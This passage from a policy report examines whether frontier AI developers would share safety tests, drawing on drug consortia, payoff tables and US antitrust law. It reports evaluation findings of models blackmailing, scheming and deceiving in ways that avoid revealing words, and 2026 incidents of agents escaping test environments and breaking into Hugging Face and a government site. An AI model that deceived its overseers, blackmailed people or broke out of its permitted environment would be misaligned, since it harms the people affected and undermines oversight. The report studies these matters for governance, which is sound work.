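For example, a prompt asked how a landlord could hide his prejudice against families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 told the landlord to judge every applicant on credit and rental history and follow fair housing law, but the grader marked this as a failure. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude. A company that tested only its own models would have had fewer chances to notice this.

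OpenAI's scoring could also magnify these mistakes, because its main measure used only the tenth of answers graded most harmful. Suppose a model answers all 1,200 prompts safely, but the grader marks 24 answers (2 percent) as completely harmful. The average score over all the answers is still 98 percent. But the worst tenth is 120 answers, including all 24 mistakes, so its average score falls to 80 percent.

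Anthropic found a fault in its own setup. It had built its software for Claude and made every model write tool requests as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's dedicated system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 percent of all conversations, often writing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Bowman and colleagues thought this did not substantially change their findings on misuse or sycophancy, but it complicated the more elaborate tests of deception.

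Mutual checking should expose problems like these. It can improve the tests even if no developer finds a hidden danger in a rival's model.

### Why the two reports do not add up to a ranking

Both companies warned against precise comparisons, partly because they tested Claude differently. Anthropic turned off Claude's extended reasoning in the main audit, while OpenAI usually left it on. That setting can change the results. In OpenAI's scheming tests, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it.

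Access to the models' reasoning was also unequal. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and published examples of it. OpenAI noticed that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with deception even while deceiving. Anthropic had to leave out tests that required OpenAI's private reasoning text. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work with that model's API.

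Some tests were probably hardest for the models of the company that wrote them. OpenAI's staff had found many of their prompts by looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, then tried them on Claude, which might have had different weaknesses. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. It also had to modify the scenarios for OpenAI's reasoning models, so the blackmail rates it reported for o3 (9 percent) and o4-mini (1 percent) cannot be compared with those of the other models.

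OpenAI's models accept a separate "developer message" with standing instructions, which Claude lacks. To make the comparison fairer, OpenAI also left this message out of a test in which students try to trick a maths tutor into revealing answers. With the message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75.

The companies could have solved part of this by running the same test on the same models with identical settings. Any differences between their results would then have been due to their laboratories' methods or to chance. The kidney project's three laboratories all measured KIM-1, but the 2025 reports have no equivalent shared test.

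The companies also disagreed about how much work the exercise took. OpenAI found the tests mostly straightforward to run and thought standard software would make future rounds easier. Bowman and colleagues said close coordination took a lot of organisation and would remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought publishing test materials, as Anthropic had done with SHADE-Arena, would be an easier way to reach more developers, although published tests can end up in models' training data.

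### A second round, still under negotiation

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had discussed testing each other's models again, this time under a legally binding contract. The talks covered models already on sale and excluded unreleased ones, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. By late 2026, there was no public sign of a completed agreement or a second set of results.

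Under the proposal, neither company would retain the other's data. If this means that the developer whose model is being tested must delete the prompts, it would protect the tests from leaking into training. But *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the promise as covering data collected during the testing, which could include the model's answers. If the tester had to delete those, nobody could recheck the grades later, and OpenAI found its grading errors only by rereading answers.

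Testing only released models also limits the benefit. A rival's findings can help fix a product or improve the next one, but they come too late to stop the tested model's release. Elon Musk proposed in September that competing laboratories test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

### After agents escaped from their tests

Developers learned of a more urgent problem with their testing that summer, when agents escaped from test environments. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. By the end of September, Google, Anthropic and Meta had also confirmed escapes, according to Fladgate. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable.

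All four companies belong to the Forum, and its agreement covers models' ability to act autonomously, so they could have exchanged details in private. They do not seem to have published joint findings or a common procedure for keeping agents inside a test. The Forum's new rating framework grades ways for people to get around safeguards, so it does not cover these agents, which left their test environments on their own. The talks about mutual testing may have begun before the attack on Hugging Face, so they were not clearly a response to it.

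The companies' main joint response was a plan for another organisation. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They modelled the plan on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

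Li Jia (2026) gives more detail on the plan in a Chinese-language article that cites The Information. The White House had considered an AI regulator run jointly with industry, but the idea stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Their new authority would write rules for reporting safety incidents, support outside testing before release and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of the first evaluations.

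The launch was planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern without solving the problem.

### A consortium without a regulator

The Forum is in some ways the AI counterpart of a drug consortium. Its members are rivals with similar problems, and it has no product to sell. It has a paid director and a signed legal agreement, which many drug consortia struggled to get. It began with jailbreaks and dangerous requests, where companies can help each other without revealing how they build their models. A private channel may also encourage candour. The commenter on the information-sharing agreement suggests that company lawyers and press officers might let researchers share sensitive findings with rivals, even when they would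 never approve publication.

Critics can reply that the Forum is neutral only among its members. Those members fund it and control its board, so it would have little reason to resist if all six preferred an easy test. At the Biomarkers Consortium, by contrast, two government agencies could veto any project.

The Forum also has no equivalent of the FDA's reviewers, who found the flaws in the kidney consortium's studies. Its members can criticise each other's work in private, and the 2025 exercise suggests they would do so competently. But no regulator has promised to accept a test that withstands this criticism, so a company gains less by contributing.

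Companies might share less if a regulator were present, because a jailbreak they reported could become evidence against them. The Forum has called for clearer legal protections for those who share information. A regulator could reduce the problem by reviewing only finished tests and leaving members' day-to-day warnings confidential.

Australia may soon have a regulator that could do this. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, the government announced plans to require incident reports and independent evaluations of frontier models (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). It also accepted a recommendation to explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. It has not yet drafted the law or said which tests would count.

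## Whether frontier AI developers have reason to share

Companies would gain more from contributing to a shared test if a regulator promised to accept it. An example with two invented AI companies shows how much difference that promise could make.

### Two companies and a test

Each company can build a safety test and give it to the other. This costs the builder 3 units, and each test is worth 2 units to each company. The table shows the net gains, with company A's gain listed first.

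| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A withholds | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose contributing a test costs a developer 3 units, and each contributed test is worth 2 units to each of two developers, A and B. If both contribute, each gets two tests worth 4 in total and gains 1 after costs. But whatever the other does, each developer is 1 unit better off withholding its test, because the test costs it 3 and is worth only 2 to it. If both withhold for this reason, neither gains anything. Economists call using a shared resource without contributing to it "free riding".

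Now suppose a regulator agrees to accept results from these tests, which makes each test worth 4 to each company.

| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| A withholds | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A now gains by contributing even if B contributes nothing, because A's own test is worth more to A than it costs. This assumes that A cares only about its own gain. If A contributes alone, B ends up 3 units ahead, and a company that thinks it is in a race may refuse to give a rival that lead.

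Companies can also solve this problem without a regulator by signing a contract under which neither builds a test unless both do. Each then chooses between gaining 1 and gaining nothing. SEMATECH's compulsory dues worked in a similar way. The weakness of such a contract is that a company can meet its obligation with its least useful test.

Drug consortia cannot stop free riders from using their tools, because regulators require any tool they endorse to be publicly available, as Karpen and colleagues explain. A company that gave nothing to the kidney project can use the KIM-1 marker on the same terms as Merck and Novartis. Both companies still had reason to contribute, because the FDA's acceptance made the marker more useful in their own studies.

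Contributors also get benefits that free riders don't. They help choose which tool to develop and for what use, and their data shape the evidence. A consortium can ask the FDA for a scientific liaison, so its members learn early what the agency wants. They may also avoid some expensive mistakes. Knight and colleagues describe companies separately spending millions, sometimes billions, and reaching the same dead ends.

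AI developers can get some of these extras from a consortium, such as early access to others' findings. But without a regulator's promise, their position is closer to the first table than the second.

### Reasons to withhold

An AI test can improve a rival's model, whereas a marker of kidney damage does not make a rival's drug any better. A standard way of training a model is to have it attempt the problems in a programming test thousands of times and reward the answers that pass, so anyone who shares a good private test of programming is also sharing training material. Even a rival that keeps the problems out of training can use them to choose between versions of its model.

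OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath barred Epoch AI from showing the problems to anyone else without permission, which suggests that developers see good questions as worth owning. They have less reason to withhold safety tests, because if a rival trains its model to refuse a shared set of dangerous prompts, the public benefits and the contributor loses little.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would exempt some exchanges about AI risks from competition law if the recipient used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. These conditions are sensible, but a contributor would find it hard to check what a rival's engineers had done with a test.

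Test results can also embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits. A record showing that a developer knew about a weakness before someone exploited it could help a plaintiff. MLCommons withheld the names of all 39 systems in its jailbreak results, and private exchanges carry a similar risk if the records leak. The industry group NetChoice objected that the audits and data-sharing duties proposed in a bipartisan federal bill could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Companies with this concern will worry more about sharing data with competitors than with auditors.

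Politics has made this concern stronger. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their planned investigations include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Investigators could look in a consortium's files too. The Senate bill would keep secret only the notices that companies send to the government before they agree to slow down or limit their work, not the test results they exchange.

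The third reason to withhold is that AI products change quickly. The FDA took more than three years to review the Alzheimer's simulator, whereas OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. A consortium that worked at the pace of drug qualification would deliver tests for models that developers no longer sold. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because evaluation methods usually stay useful longer than test questions. A good way of measuring a grader's mistakes will still be useful after developers replace the model being graded. Rapid change also makes sharing less risky, since last year's results reveal less about this year's product.

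### Reasons to share

Common threats are the reason to share with the best evidence, because companies have acted on them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged jailbreaks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said at a briefing in September 2026 that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

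The threats that move companies to act often threaten their businesses too. When the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) announced the Senate bill on 23 July, the first danger it named was distillation by foreign adversaries. A developer loses money when someone copies its model this way, but it has a less direct interest in helping rivals measure, say, whether their chatbots mislead vulnerable users.

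Customers might also press developers to share. Buyers gave chip vendors a reason to accept MLPerf's common rules, but an AI developer gains from a safety comparison only if its model does well and buyers care about the result. A developer that expects a poor result has reason to keep comparisons difficult. Customers may be satisfied with a grade from MLCommons, which would not require developers to share their own tests.

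Insurers could have more influence. An insurer that covers businesses against damage caused by AI needs to know how often models fail, and it will not want to rely on figures that each developer calculates in its own way. If it offered cheaper cover for models that passed a common test, it would be doing some of what the FDA does when it accepts a biomarker. Cheaper cover is a plausible motive for developers to share, but they have not visibly acted on it so far.

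Developers also have a shared reputation to protect, since an accident at one company can make the public distrust all of them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the industry treated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a warning. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most capable models, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him the same day. But a company can get most of the reputational benefit by making a public promise or inviting in an outside evaluator, without sharing anything with its rivals.

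Companies may also cooperate to avoid stricter laws, and some proposals would restrict them severely. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require Congress to approve every AI company worth $1 billion or more (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would propose a ban on superintelligent AI.

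Developers have responded by supporting milder rules. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that in June, OpenAI urged Congress to build on existing state laws, including a relatively strong one in Illinois that Anthropic also supports. Companies grew impatient because states were acting before Congress could override them. Lehane added "Whatever we can get through" when he listed the federal proposals that OpenAI supported that September.

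This shows that developers will accept rules to avoid worse ones, but it is not evidence that they will share tests. If a joint safety project persuaded Congress to regulate the industry less strictly, companies that had stayed out of it would benefit too, so developers would again have a reason to free-ride.

### What could replace the placebo arm

The Alzheimer's coalition avoided many of these problems by pooling control-arm records, which were useful to every member and revealed little about any member's drug. AI developers have several kinds of material that share some of these qualities.

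**Human baselines** are the closest match, because some AI studies have a real control arm. To find out whether a chatbot helps novices with a biology task, researchers can give the chatbot to half the volunteers and limit the other half to ordinary sources. The control group's results contain no information about the model. Combining control-group records from several companies would show how well people do without AI and how many volunteers a study needs.

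That could prevent expensive mistakes. Suppose a company expects 10 percent of unaided novices to succeed and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent. By the standard formula, it needs about 200 people in each group. If 30 percent actually succeed unaided, detecting a rise to 40 percent takes about 350 per group, so the planned study would be much too small.

Results from human volunteers also remain useful when a new model comes out. But companies can pool them only if the volunteers did the same task under similar conditions. A neutral host would also have to protect any hazardous details. Researchers must keep the control group away from AI, which is harder now that search engines show AI-generated answers.

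Developers lose less by sharing scorer error rates, which reveal almost nothing about a product. Suppose two companies use automatic graders, and each reports that 5 percent of its chatbot's answers break the rules.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured violations | 5% | 5% |
| Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | 1% | 4% |
| Harmful answers missed | 10% | 10% |
| Estimated true violations | 4.5% | 1.2% |

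To get the last row, an analyst subtracts the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then divides by 1 minus both error rates. For A, this is (0.05 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01 − 0.10), or about 0.045. A's chatbot breaks the rules almost four times as often as B's, although the reported scores are identical.

The companies would have to measure the grader's errors the same way, ideally by having people grade a common set of answers. A full list of the grader's mistakes could help someone fool it, but two error rates would not. Sharing those rates seems the best place to start.

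**Results on open-weight models** reveal nothing about the company's own product, because anyone can download the model. For the same reason, pooling ordinary scores would save money but provide little that others could not find out themselves. The results would be more useful for checking each company's methods. Suppose two companies run the same 1,000 problems on the same open model, and one gets 62 percent while the other gets 54. The gap must come from their software, settings or chance, so a 4-point difference between their own models would not show which is better. The companies would then know to find the cause before comparing anything else.

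**Results on retired models** are most like the control-arm records in that companies have already paid for them. Outsiders can no longer test many of these models, so the company's records may be irreplaceable. They could show which questions are too easy or have faulty answers. Scores on ordinary questions are fairly safe to share. A list of successful jailbreaks is riskier because new models often inherit weaknesses from old ones, so the same jailbreaks might still work on the current product. Old records are less useful if nobody saved the test settings.

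Sharing failed test designs could keep rivals from making the same mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published some of theirs, including faults in the tests they ran on each other's models in 2025. Describing a failed test may reveal what a company worries about, but the main drawback is the time it takes to write up. Companies can therefore volunteer their failures easily, but it is hard to require them to do so because a company can always claim it has none worth reporting.

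All five materials would help companies find out whether their tests work, but would reveal less about which current models are dangerous. The Alzheimer's coalition accepted a similar limitation when it left out the drug arms.

### What competition law permits

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

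Holland & Knight explain why both the wording and the substance of an agreement between rivals matter. A court could treat an agreement to slow down together as an illegal limit on output, even if the companies made it for safety. An agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own schedule would look very different. Joint work on tests is an agreement of the second kind, provided the companies do not use it to agree on release dates or prices.

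Congress passed a law for such projects in 1984, originally for joint research and development. It added joint production in 1993 and standards organisations in 2004, as the U.S. Department of Justice recounts in its manual. The law is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* lists three protections:

- Courts must apply the rule of reason to the venture.
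- The venture may recover its legal fees if it wins a damages case.
- If it loses, it may have to pay only the damage it actually caused.

The first two are automatic, but the third applies only if the venture has notified the government. If a smaller company proved that a consortium's illegal conduct had cost it $10 million, ordinary competition law would triple the award to $30 million. A venture that had notified the government would owe $10 million, plus interest and the company's legal costs.

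Notification does not require members to publish their research. The U.S. Department of Justice's template *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* calls for the members' identities and nationalities and the venture's nature and objectives. Notification also does not make the venture legal. Under the U.S. Code, the limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the notification, so if a group had given notice of a project on test methods, the limit would not apply to a deal on release dates.

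SEMATECH, the chip makers' consortium, used this law's legal protection, and the government paid about half its budget in the early years. Its members were reluctant to share the manufacturing methods that set them apart, so the consortium turned to improving the equipment they all bought from outside suppliers. AI's nearest equivalents to that equipment are graders, test software and secure environments for running agents. MLCommons has filed a notification under the same law, so AI groups can use it too.

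When Congress amended the law in 1993, it found that businesses may have "mistakenly perceived" competition law as an obstacle to useful cooperation. AI developers could make the same mistake today because official guidance is missing. In 2000, the FTC, which enforces competition law with the Justice Department, issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The two agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The agencies were still working on the replacement in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked lawyers what it should contain.

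Officials have given some informal reassurance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer that had a concern. He also pointed to a 2014 policy statement that well-designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to break the law. In September he was considering updating the statement to cover AI, but no company had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

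The Senate bill would offer firmer protection. It would let companies exchange information, software, data and staff to test for certain risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. They would have to act in good faith and almost entirely for that purpose, and to prove this if sued. Tests of bias, general accuracy or ordinary programming would qualify only if they related to a listed risk.

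The bill also covers agreements to delay or limit AI development, if the companies first give the Justice Department written notice. This provision is far more controversial than the one on sharing tests, and the two could succeed or fail together. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating that bill at the end of November, and it was unclear whether an exemption would survive.

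Developers disagree on whether they need a legal waiver. Amodei asked for a narrow one, whereas Lehane said the three companies could coordinate on safety without it. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked for a broad exemption to carry out a coordinated slowdown. Some of the disagreement disappears when we consider the activities separately, because a joint slowdown carries much more legal risk than a joint study of graders.

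In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. Guidance would not prevent private lawsuits, though courts might find it persuasive. A consortium that wanted to share error rates could reasonably ask for such a letter and file a notification without waiting for Congress.

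### Pressure from outside

By December 2026, developers had to reveal more about their testing than a year earlier, because of government requirements and their own promises. The table shows who receives the information.

| Source of pressure | Is it binding? | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The European Commission |
| EU code of practice | Developers choose whether to sign | The Commission's AI Office, with some summaries for the public |
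| State laws on frontier AI | Yes, though New York's begins in January 2027 | State officials and the public |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Federal agencies |
| Pledges to embed evaluators | No | Outside evaluators |
| White House accord | No | External auditors and company boards |

None of these requires a developer to share anything with a rival.

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models itself and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's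 risks and the tests used to assess them. The code's introduction recognises the benefits of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but does not require anyone to share them.

California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. New York's law has similar aims. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would add reviews by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An earlier draft called for audits twice a year. By late November, co-author Lori Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Such audits let an outsider examine a company's tests. An auditor with several clients could notice that one company's method was better, but its confidentiality agreements would determine whether it could tell the others.

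In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government review their models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that agencies would also develop a classified process for benchmarking the models. The process could produce good tests, but developers could learn only what officials chose to tell them.

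The plan to embed evaluators may do more to develop shared methods. Amodei proposed giving organisations such as METR access similar to an employee's, much as government supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. If the same evaluator worked inside both companies, it could compare their tests without either seeing the other's. The companies would only have to let it publish general lessons about which methods failed.

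The White House accord of 29 September has less to do with shared testing, since a company could meet all its terms without using the same tests as anyone else. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Six companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but nobody can enforce it in court.

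### Sceptics and optimists

Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share this concern. One expert on the Chamber of Commerce's panel noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

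A consortium could reduce this danger by admitting smaller companies and publishing its methods. But that would not answer a second objection from Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, who said AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. Each can test its own model and hire outside evaluators. Government testers can compare companies' methods without giving one company's tests to another. On this view, sharing between rivals adds legal and commercial risks to work that can be done without it.

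The objection is strong, but it holds only if CAISI and outside evaluators pass on what they learn. Developers that CAISI tests see only their own results, and separate contracts could leave an outside evaluator's clients in the same position. Companies that compared their graders directly would not need anyone else's permission to learn from the comparison.

Optimists think the companies already have enough freedom to cooperate on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller), a lawyer argues that several existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Lehane cites airlines as an industry whose members help each other with safety. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption or a promise from a regulator, so they found at least some cooperation worthwhile.

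The optimists' case is strongest for information that is cheap to produce and that companies can exchange on equal terms. Suppose two companies can each measure their own grader's errors at a cost of 1 unit, and a comparison is worth 2 units to each. A neutral host could collect both sets of figures and release them only to a company that had supplied its own. Each company would gain 1 unit by taking part, and a company that withheld its figures would get nothing. Drug consortia could not use this rule for their finished tools, because regulators required those to be public.

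Larger projects, such as a new set of biological tests, would still be expensive and would help rivals that had not paid for them. A regulator could give developers a reason to contribute anyway, as the FDA did for drug companies. The EU's AI Office is well placed to try, because developers already have to give it evidence about their models. If it agreed to accept a particular shared test as evidence about a particular risk, every developer selling in Europe would have a reason to help build that test.
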